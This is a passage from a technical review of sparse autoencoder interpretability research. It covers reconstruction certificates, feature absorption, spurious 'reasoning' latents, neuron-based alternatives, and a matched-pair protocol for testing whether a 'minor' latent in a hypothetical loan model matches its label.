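- ε is the reconstruction-loss gap, the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model running on reconstructions from all latents.
- η is the support mismatch, the probability that a new text needs a latent outside the pool.
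- Δ is the largest difference that any two losses can have.

On any text, the original model's loss is at most the loss with the full reconstruction plus the difference between the two losses, which averages ε. Restricting the latents to the pool affects the loss only when a text requires a latent outside the pool. This happens with probability η and changes the loss by at most Δ.

A model's loss normally has no upper limit, because the model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal avoid this by averaging the model's prediction with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, Δ is then about 17 bits. They estimate the terms on held-out text and add a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. The bound counts as a certificate if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing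 uniformly.

The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, with losses in bits. The limit is the value the bound approaches as the sample grows.

| Layer | Proxy risk | Reconstruction-loss gap | Support mismatch | Limit of the bound | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.009 | 26.29 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 0.014 | 25.24 | 0.000 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 0.020 | 19.32 | 0.147 |
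| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 0.052 | 17.05 | 0.181 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 0.020 | 12.52 | 0.362 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 0.012 | 10.72 | 0.466 |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 0.009 | 10.55 | 0.496 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.003 | 7.17 | 0.670 |

At layers 4 to 16 the limit is above 16.97 bits, so with these measured values no amount of evaluation text could produce a certificate. Layer 16 exceeds this threshold by only 0.08 bits. Its proxy risk and gap add up to 16.17, and the support mismatch raises the total above 16.97. More calibration text can reduce the mismatch. At layer 30, eight times as much lowered it from 0.247 to 0.003. A larger calibration set might therefore change the result for layer 16, but layers 4, 8 and 12 would fail even with no mismatch.

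Passing is also weak evidence that an SAE preserves what the model computes. The proxy risk already includes the damage from reconstruction, and the bound then adds the gap, so the bound is roughly the model's own loss plus twice the gap. The model's own loss is 5.29 bits, so an SAE with little mismatch fails only if reconstruction adds more than about 5.8 bits. The SAE at layer 20 can receive a certificate even though the model running on it agrees with the original model on the most likely token only 36% of the time.

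Results at early layers may be poor because errors have more layers in which to grow. To test this, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original and reconstructed runs a few layers after the reconstruction, as well as at the end. Reconstructions at layers 4 and 8 were already noticeably off at the start, and the divergence grew sharply within one or two layers. At layers 24 to 30, it started small and hardly grew. The late SAEs therefore do better partly because their reconstructions are better, and not only because fewer layers follow them. This pattern doesn't hold for every model, since the choice of layer made little difference in GPT-2 Small, which is older and much smaller.

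In one example, the prompt states that every violinist is a musician, that no musician is completely silent on stage, and that Mira is a violinist. It stops just before the last word of the conclusion, "silent". Llama-3-8B predicts that word. It predicts an exclamation mark instead when the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations at layer 12, but still predicts "silent" when the replacement is at layer 24. One of the most active latents at layer 24 promotes the words "silent", "silence" and "quiet".

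The low scores may be partly due to how the study ran the SAEs. It kept only the k strongest latents, with k = 64 in the main tests, regardless of how each SAE was trained. An SAE trained with a learned threshold for each latent may need more than 64 latents on some tokens, and dropping the extra ones loses information. The results for layers 4 to 16 therefore apply to those SAEs only under this rule, and the SAEs might score higher under the rule they were trained with.

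The certificate also covers only predictions. In a further test, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the strengths of the active latents but assigned them to other latents at random, using the same reassignment for every text. The reconstruction-loss gap rose substantially in all three models they studied, so it matters which latents are active, not just how many. But the gap would also rise for any other learned dictionary, including one whose latents mean nothing to a person. A certified SAE could still have a latent labeled "minor" that responds to the word "school".

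### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. Then they trained SAEs of four designs on this data, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time to match the data's number of features and sparsity. Two designs were TopK and JumpReLU. The others were BatchTopK, which selects the strongest latents across a whole batch of activations, and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

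Recovery was measured by the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest decoder direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK had a decoder direction with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

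In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times rarer than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Getting a rare feature wrong adds little to an SAE's total error, because the feature is seldom present. An SAE may therefore miss a property such as "the applicant is a minor", which few texts have.

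With so many directions in 100 dimensions, quite different sets of them can reconstruct the same activations fairly well. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike the features of real text. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK's advantage disappeared on activations from a real model.

### Partly random SAEs as a baseline

For real activations, where they could not measure recovery, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores if it has had little chance to learn. They trained ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with versions in which they restricted one component:

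- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- Frozen encoder: the directions along which the encoder reads the activations stay random.

They used three tests besides explained variance. To test interpretability, they had one language model describe each latent in the usual way and a second use the description to predict which of 100 other passages would activate it. For probing, they used a classifier to predict a property, such as a text's sentiment or language, from one or five latents. For causal editing, they transferred selected latent values, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

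The best baseline differed between tests but always came close to the trained SAE, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The table gives the results for BatchTopK, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
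| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every test, and the frozen decoder is clearly worse at causal editing. Across all the models and layers tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Training helps, but on some tests it helps so little that a good score is poor evidence that the SAE has found the model's features. Among more than 70,000 latents, a few will correlate with almost any property by chance.

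The soft-frozen decoder is the baseline most open to objection, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room to learn. A direction d of length 1 at exactly that similarity to its random start r has the form:

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

Here u can be any direction of length 1 at right angles to r, including one that the model uses. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 is far above chance. If ten latents share the same u but have unrelated starting directions, the random parts largely cancel when the latents are added, and the sum has a similarity of about 0.92 to u.

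Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. This rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, but a latent could still have a similarity of 0.6 to it, or a group of latents could represent it together. They address the second possibility with the probes on five latents, where the baselines stay within 3–8% of the trained SAEs. They also tighten the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the largest possible component along u from 0.6 to 0.31. The causal editing score falls only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the score for probing with one latent falls from 0.66 to 0.64.

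The objection is strongest for causal editing, where only the soft-frozen decoder performs about as well as the trained SAE. With fully random decoder directions the score drops to 0.55, so the small changes in direction that the soft-frozen version allows seem to matter. On probing, the best baseline is the fully frozen decoder, to which the objection does not apply. But its encoder was still free to learn when each latent should be active, which is what probing and interpretability depend on. Every baseline has a trained part, and the high scores could be due to that part having learned something real.

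### Training on the model's own text

An SAE's latents also depend on the text used to train it. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that text unfamiliar to the model leads to latents that describe the text and not the model. They therefore had each model generate the text for training its SAE, starting from only the marker that opens a document. "Faithful" here means true to the model's own activations, not following a rule.

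They call a latent "fake" if it is active on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. In 5 of 7 models, SAEs trained on the model's own text had a smaller share of fake latents than SAEs trained on web text. This measure is rough. It would miss a latent that responds only to the word "school", since that word is rare in random tokens. It can also count useful latents as fake. Sun and colleagues, in the study of dense latents described earlier, found that some latents that are active very often serve a function in the model.

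Cho and colleagues also trained each SAE twice from different random starting values and matched the latents of the two versions one to one. A latent counted as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. For Pythia 2.8B, training on the model's own text gave 29% shared latents, compared with 13–22% for collections of instructions and answers, which are unfamiliar to this model. Ordinary web text usually gave an equal or higher share than the model's own text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 9.1% with the model's own text and 9.4% and 10.7% with two collections that include web text.

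The Llama numbers are all low, which matters more than the differences between them. About nine in ten latents had no close counterpart when the researchers changed only the random starting values, whatever the training text. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents and was trained on 150 million tokens, which is small compared with the public collections, so the figure may not apply to those. Still, a finding about one latent is more convincing if a second SAE has a latent that behaves the same way. SAEs trained on the model's own text were better for prediction tasks, with probes on them doing best in 12 of 18 comparisons.

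### The argument for using neurons instead

Some researchers now propose doing without SAEs. MLP neurons are parts of the model and together produce the MLP's whole output, so using them requires no reconstruction that could leave something out. Arora and colleagues traced circuits directly through neurons, avoiding the error terms that come with learned dictionaries.

Researchers had moved away from neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave this as its reason for looking for other units, and cited a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition. Cammarata, who helped find some of the original evidence, now thinks he and others misread it. They had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons, and assumed that later neurons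 read it back out. According to Cammarata, no later neuron does. He also retrained Inception v1 with modern changes to its architecture but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

Cammarata's evidence for language models is more preliminary. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, while another 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributes much of the apparent mixing to gradual growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two, and on how far one looks into weak activations.

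Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a replacement test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. On each token, they kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the selected experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. A judge model given short descriptions of the neurons could also distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

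The 7.8% comes from a single model. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in other models and found that the smallest Gemma 3 model has to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. Even a small share of a large model's neurons is a lot for a person to follow. Bushnaq's warning about small rises in loss also applies here. So does the problem of averages, since the weak activations could matter in precisely the rare cases a researcher cares about. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes a related point in reply to the two Goodfire papers, that interpretability was meant to help anticipate what models do in unexpected situations.

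Shone and Dunlap address two further objections to neurons: that a model represents a concept differently from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over too many neurons to read. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

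Neurons can still have misleading labels. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the name "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description covers only the texts that activate it and omits the name, so someone relying on the description would miss what the neuron contributes.

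Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. For detecting harmful text, the neurons were generally better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

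## Spurious activations and how to test for them

A latent labeled "minor" can fail to match its label in two ways. A false positive is a text that activates the latent without meeting the criterion, such as the schoolteacher's loan application. A false negative is a text that meets the criterion but doesn't activate the latent, such as the application from the 17-year-old with a full-time job. False positives are the spurious activations defined earlier. The two errors often occur together. For example, a latent that responds only to the word "school" produces both.

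### Counting the errors

To count these errors, we can treat the latent as a classifier that answers "yes" whenever it is active. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) scores latents this way on artificial data, where the true features are known. Three measures are useful:

- The false-positive rate is the share of texts without the property that activate the latent.
- The false-negative rate is the share of texts with the property that leave it inactive. The remaining share is the recall.
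- Precision is the share of activating texts that have the property.

When a property is rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 50 of them from minors. The latent is active on 45 of the minors' applications and on 95 of the 950 from adults. The false-negative and false-positive rates are both 10%, but the precision is only 45/140, or 32%, so most of the applications that activate the latent come from adults.

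Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most, which can miss both errors. This method leaves out texts that don't activate the latent, so the description may fit many of those too. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warned that such overly broad descriptions create an illusion of interpretability.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often latents fail to activate on texts similar to those that activate them. They used a Gemma Scope sparse autoencoder with about a million latents. For each latent they tested, they gave a language model 15 activating passages, asked it for 10 similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23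 on a fifth or fewer.

Flaws in the new passages did not cause the failures. Raters who did not know where each passage came from judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from its activating passages, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. However, this measure compares a latent with its own examples and not with a criterion. A latent that responds only to "school" would score well, since the new passages would mention school too.

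### Cue words

Many errors come from words that usually accompany the property a latent is meant to detect. When a model reasons in writing, it often writes "wait" as it revises a step. A latent that detects "wait" will therefore be more active on reasoning than on other text, but it will also activate on a request to wait in the lobby and miss a change of plan expressed in other words.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, removed such cue words and tested whether SAEs could still detect backtracking in reasoning. Two standard SAEs, trained on the activations of single tokens, had a recall below 5%, while an SAE trained on activations averaged over whole passages reached 66%. All the SAEs used activations from the same layer of the same model, so the token-level SAEs missed information that was present there. An SAE trained to reconstruct each token's activation is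 rewarded for representing which word the token is, and may use its few active latents for that instead of for the meaning of the passage.

### Feature absorption

A latent can also be inactive on some inputs that have its feature because another latent represents the feature there. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this feature absorption and traced it to the sparsity penalty. It occurs when one feature implies another. For example, if a token is the word "short", it starts with S.

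Suppose the two features have directions s and w, at right angles and of length 1. On the word "short" both have strength 1, so the activation is s + w. An SAE can rebuild it exactly in two ways:

- Two latents with directions s and w are both active with strength 1. The sum of the strengths is 2.
- One latent with direction (s + w)/√2 is active with strength √2, and the latent for s is inactive. The sum is about 1.41.

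The second solution has a lower penalty and the same reconstruction error, so training favours it. The penalty is also lower if it counts active latents, because the second solution has one active latent instead of two. The first latent then responds to words that start with S, except "short".

Chanin and colleagues first produced this effect with four artificial features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature did not activate if the more specific feature was present.

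Chanin and colleagues then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent at layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall). It was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's was, but the latent activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

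So the model still had the information about the first letter and used it, although the latent that seemed to represent it did not activate. Such gaps can be hard to predict. *SAEBench* (2025) describes a latent that might activate on 95% of words starting with S but not on an arbitrary 5%. In the loan model, a latent for "primary-school pupil" could absorb the direction for "minor", and the "minor" latent would then not activate for the youngest applicants. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, and was more common in wider and sparser ones.

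### Limits on how many latents may be active

In a TopK SAE, a latent can also be inactive just because K others are stronger. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked whether the same latents stayed active. They mostly used GPT-2, with one averaged activation per text. Common latents were stable, but rare ones often became inactive.

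Rare latents were less stable with a larger K, even though a larger K leaves room for more latents. Raising K from 32 to 128 lowered the share of rare latents that stayed active from 64.5% to 49.7%, while the number of latents in the SAE made little difference. This seems to happen because readings are closer together near a lower cutoff, so a small change can reorder them. After a paraphrase, 94.1% of the active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

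Huang and colleagues partly fixed this by training the SAE to keep a text's active latents above their competitors on its paraphrase. On new texts, the share of rare latents that stayed active rose from 46.7% to 55.5%. This training helped less in a Qwen model and not at all in a Gemma model. They also note that it is not always an error when a latent drops out, since the latent may represent a detail of the wording that the paraphrase changed.

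### Testing "reasoning" latents

The most thorough search for spurious activations so far concerns reasoning. Several research groups had looked for latents that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and had called them reasoning features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, asked whether such latents meet three criteria:

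- Reasoning specificity: the latent is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- Non-spurious correlation: it does not respond to other text that merely contains typical phrases, such as "therefore".
- Semantic invariance: it stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in another style without changing the logic.

They selected candidates using the first criterion. The main experiments covered three models: Gemma 3 12B and 4B at three layers each, and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason, at one layer. The reasoning texts came from two collections, one on mathematics and one on general questions, and the other texts came from a large general corpus. They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's highest activation on each text. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's d:

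d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on other texts) / pooled standard deviation

If a latent averages 3 on reasoning texts and 1 on other texts, with a standard deviation of 2, then Cohen's d is 1. The 100 highest-ranked latents in each configuration (a combination of model, layer and collection of reasoning texts) became the candidates. Their average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across configurations, a medium to large difference.

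#### Token injection

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each candidate latent was most active and inserted a few of them into the non-reasoning texts. In some versions, they put three tokens at the start, scattered three through the text, or replaced other words with them. In others, they inserted short sequences, or tokens along with the words that usually precede them. For each version, they compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's d. They then classified the latent by its largest effect across the versions.

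| Class | Effect of injection | Share of candidates, lowest to highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of 0.8 or more | 23–66% | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% | 18% |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% | 26% |

The shares are for the 14 main configurations. The first three classes together contain the 45–90% of candidates that responded to a few injected tokens. Chance is unlikely to explain this, even with the best of eight versions counted, because with 500 texts in each group a d of 0.2 is about three standard errors from zero.

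But the 45–90% includes latents that respond weakly to typical words, and these may respond to other things as well. The results also depend on the model. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which the appendices cover, only 1–8% of the candidates were token-driven, and the total for all three classes was as low as 43%.

Injection also did not always activate latents as strongly as reasoning texts did. In one configuration for Gemma 3 12B, the mean activation rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning texts, but a few very strong latents dominate these means. The median rose from 26 to 69, well short of the 144 on reasoning texts.

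#### Counterexamples and paraphrases

A second test covered up to 20 latents from each configuration that did not respond to injected tokens. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received each latent's top tokens and some reasoning texts that strongly activated it, and proposed a pattern the latent might be detecting. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning texts with that pattern, as possible false positives, and paraphrases of the activating reasoning texts, as possible false negatives.

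A false positive had to activate the latent at more than half of its highest activation on the original reasoning texts, and a false negative had to stay below a twentieth of that maximum. For a maximum of 600, the limits would be 300 and 30. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round and stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it had found three valid examples of each. It then gave a verdict on the latent.

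Gemini judged none of the 248 latents to be a genuine reasoning feature, and it rejected 236 of them with high confidence. One latent in Gemma 3 4B activated on the word "I" in phrases such as "First, I need to". It activated just as strongly on text about someone planning to wipe a table, but not on a division problem whose solution did not use the phrase. Another latent activated on words such as "separately" and "individually", including in a text about packing china.

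### Why sparsity may favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also proved a theorem about how a sparsity penalty could lead to such latents. They model the activation on a reasoning text as the sum of two parts:

h = av₁ + bg

The vector v₁ is the direction of a cue that all reasoning texts share, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that differs from one reasoning text to the next. It is random, with an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over n other directions. Scaled by b, it has an average squared length, or energy, of b².

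The SAE in this model is ideal, with one latent for each direction, so without a penalty it could rebuild h perfectly. With a penalty of λ times the sum of the strengths, the best solution lowers the size of every reading by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. A strong cue loses little. The readings of the varied part have a typical size of b/√n, so if n is large, most of them are below λ/2 and disappear. What matters is the ratio of the threshold to this typical size:

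u = λ√n / (2b)

The theorem states that the energy that survives from the varied part is at most:

b² × 2φ(u)/u, where φ(u) = e^(−u²/2)/√(2π)

For a penalty ratio λ/b of 0.3 and 100 dimensions, u is 0.3 × 10/2 = 1.5. Since φ(1.5) is about 0.130, at most 2 × 0.130/1.5, or about 17%, of the energy survives. With 400 dimensions, u is 3 and the bound is about 0.3%. Both bounds are loose, as an exact formula in the proof gives 4.6% and 0.04%. A cue with the same energy as the whole varied part (a = b) would keep 0.85², or 72%, for any number of dimensions.

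The result depends on the assumption that the cue is the only thing all reasoning texts have in common. The penalty favours any component that is concentrated in one direction, whether it represents a word or a meaning. If a model had a stable direction for drawing an inference, the same calculation would favour a latent for that direction. The theorem explains how the penalty could favour a latent for the cue if reasoning has no such direction, but it is not evidence that reasoning lacks one.

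It also describes an ideal SAE whose directions are fixed rather than learned. A second theorem covers TopK, but the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs in most of the main experiments use JumpReLU. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their tests.

### How much the rejections prove

A search for a few counterexamples could reject almost any latent. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind and needed only three counterexamples of each. If a latent is wrong on 10% of such texts, independently of one another, the chance of at least three errors in 50 is 89%, and the chance of at least three of both kinds is about 79%. Most latents this accurate would fail, and even more would if the search adapted to their weaknesses. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that SAE latents in general are not robust to targeted changes in the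 input, so failing under a directed search does not distinguish reasoning latents from other latents.

The search was quick, however, which suggests that the errors were frequent. Of the 153 latents for which Ma and colleagues give figures, 75% failed within two rounds, or ten texts of each kind. A latent with error rates of 10% would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of failing that quickly, so the latents must have been wrong on a large share of the texts that Gemini wrote for them. Gemini wrote these texts to cause errors, so the results don't show how often the latents are wrong on ordinary text.

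Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test a latent known to be good, so they don't show whether a good latent can pass. The appendices add three models and two other ways of ranking latents, and every latent tested there fails too. A latent for French text could have served as a control, tested on English passages full of French loanwords and on French passages rewritten in other French words. If that latent also failed, the fault would lie with the test.

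The candidate latents were also weak. In a run on Gemma 3 4B that ranked latents by AUC, the top 100 had an average AUC of only 0.667. A latent with an AUC this low hardly meets the first criterion, and it would be inactive or weak on much reasoning text even without paraphrasing. The paraphrases started from the texts with the highest activations, so any rewriting was likely to lower the activations somewhat. To interpret that drop, we would need to know how often activations on ordinary reasoning texts fall below the same threshold.

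Some of the false positives are also debatable. In one, a person assembling a bookshelf looks for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom. The study counts this as non-reasoning, but it involves a simple inference. Gemini wrote the texts, treated them as free of reasoning and gave the verdict, without a blind human check like the one Tian and colleagues did.

Error rates would make the results more informative. A latent that responds to 5% of non-reasoning texts with its cue words and one that responds to 80% can both fail the present test, though the first might still be useful. Rates also allow comparisons with other latents, probes and SAEs. For example, the recall figures from Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the problem lies in SAEs trained on single tokens.

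Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, used results from the injection and paraphrase tests as graded scores. They compared these scores with a measure that needs no written counterexamples. It uses gradients to estimate how much each earlier token influences a latent, converts the influences into shares p that add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

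H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy H is 0 if one token has all the influence and 3 if eight tokens share it equally. Latents with higher entropy tended to respond less to injected tokens (rank correlation −0.46). In pairs of one context-dependent and one token-driven latent, the context-dependent one had the higher entropy 73–84% of the time. Entropy is accurate enough to choose which latents to test first, but not to replace the tests.

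The study gives good evidence that selecting latents by their average activation on reasoning text mostly finds latents for wording. It gives weaker evidence that no single latent tracks reasoning, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address whether several latents do so together. Sets of latents also have problems. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) changed the meaning of texts in controlled ways and found that the amount of change in the set of active latents did not match people's judgements of how much the meaning had changed.

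### The steering results

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidate latents from the mathematics collection. They added each latent's direction at twice its highest activation on reasoning text, then tested the model on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | No steering | Latent 1053 | Latent 0 | Latent 578 |
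|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

Several of the drops are large, although the abstract describes the changes as minimal and the main text reports "minimal changes or degradations". One latent lowered the GPQA score by 24 points, to well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. AIME has only 30 problems, so the fall from 26.7% to 20.0% is a difference of two problems, but the fall to 10.0% is a difference of five.

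Such strong steering may simply disrupt the model, so these drops do not show that the latents represent reasoning. The experiment did not compare the results with those from random latents or weaker steering. When Lin and colleagues steered the DeepSeek model, high-entropy latents raised its score on a mathematics test by 4.6 points, but random latents raised it by 3.6 points, so most of the gain did not depend on which latents they chose.

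### A protocol with matched pairs

In ordinary texts, including legal cases and loan applications, it is hard to separate a property from its usual wording. Matched pairs of texts solve this by changing either the property or the wording and keeping the other the same. The following protocol uses the "minor" latent, but would work for any property with a clear criterion.

The first step is to write down the criterion precisely enough that two people labeling the same text independently would agree. "Under 18 on the day of the application" meets this standard better than "young". People should check the labels without knowing how the latent responds.

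**2. The test texts should be separate from those used to choose the latent and threshold.** In an SAE with 65,000 latents, about 650 would pass a test at the 1% significance level by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that the usual ways of validating latents do not control for this. The selected latent therefore has to be tested on new texts, with the threshold and the method of combining activations across tokens (for example, taking the highest) fixed in advance.

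**3. Write pairs that change the fact and keep the wording.** For example:

- Ana turns 18 on 3 May. She applied for the loan on 2 May.
- Ana turns 18 on 3 May. She applied for the loan on 4 May.

Only the first application comes from a minor. Other pairs should express the fact differently, such as with an age or a year of birth, so that no single token gives the answer. Some pairs should be easy, since a latent may fail on the dates above only because the model has not computed Ana's age by that layer.

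**4. Write pairs that keep the fact and change the wording.** Both of these applicants are minors:

- Ben is 17 and in his last year at school.
- Ben is 17 and works full time in a garage.

Both of these are adults:

- Carla is 40 and teaches at a school.
- Carla is 40 and repairs bicycles.

The texts in a pair should be about the same length, because the highest activation tends to be larger in a longer text.

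**5. Report the error rates separately for texts with and without the cue.** Suppose the researcher tests 100 texts of each kind and finds that the latent is active on the following numbers:

| | Mentions school | Does not mention school |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 96 | 40 |
| Adult | 55 | 2 |

The false-negative rate is 4% for minors whose applications mention school and 60% for other minors. The false-positive rate is 55% for adults whose applications mention school and 2% for other adults. The latent clearly depends on mentions of school, but overall error rates on ordinary files could hide this. If 90% of minors and 5% of adults mention school, overall recall is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 90%, and the overall false-positive rate is under 5%.

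The report should also give the share of pairs in which the latent is right on both texts, because a latent that is never active would still be perfectly stable when the wording changes. Each rate should have a margin of error, since even with no errors in 100 texts, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%. If the latent is meant to raise alarms, the report should also give its precision when the property is as common as it is in practice.

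**6. Controls.** Researchers should run the same procedure on a latent known to track its own criterion, using pairs written for that criterion, and on several random latents. If the known latent fails, the texts or the threshold need correcting. If a random latent does as well as the "minor" latent, the result is weak evidence. Counterexamples from a directed search help find weaknesses, but researchers should report them separately, with the number of attempts, and leave them out of the error rates.

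**7. False negatives.** A probe on the full activation can show whether the information is present when the latent is inactive. If the probe succeeds, another latent may have absorbed the feature, or the latent's activation may have fallen just below the cutoff. Retesting with a few related latents together would help distinguish these cases. If the probe also fails, the information may be at another token or layer, or the model may never have inferred that the applicant is a minor.

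## Testing whether the model uses a feature

Researchers have to intervene on the "minor" latent to find out whether the loan model's refusals depend on it. The result can be hard to interpret, because such tests can give both false positives and false negatives about whether the model uses a feature.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose a researcher has two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's age. The model refuses the minor and approves the adult. She can test whether the "minor" latent is necessary for the refusal in three steps:

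1. Run the model on the minor's application and record how strongly it favours "refuse" over "approve".
2. Run it again, but give the latent the strength it had on the adult's application.
3. Compare the results. If the model now approves the loan, it needed the latent to refuse.

To test sufficiency, she runs the model on the adult's application and sets the latent to the strength it had on the minor's. If the model now refuses, the latent is enough to cause a refusal when the rest of the application favours approval. She repeats both tests on many pairs of applications, and with random latents for comparison.

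Removing a latent and adding it can give conflicting evidence about whether the model uses it. Suppose one latent responds to the applicant's stated age and another to the date of birth, and either is enough for a refusal. Each latent is then sufficient but not necessary, so removing one changes nothing because the other still triggers the refusal. If the model refuses only when both are active, each latent is necessary but not sufficient. Removing either one ends the refusal, but adding just one while the model processes an adult's application has no effect.

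### The circuit faithfulness score

Most behaviours depend on many parts of a model, so researchers often test a whole circuit at once. They keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour remains:

faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated) / (whole model − fully ablated)

Each term in the faithfulness score is the same measurement, such as how much higher the loan model scores "refuse" than "approve". Suppose this is 4.0 for the whole model, 0.5 with every part ablated, and 3.3 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness score is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8/3.5 = 0.80, so the circuit alone reproduces 80% of the difference between the whole model and the fully ablated one.

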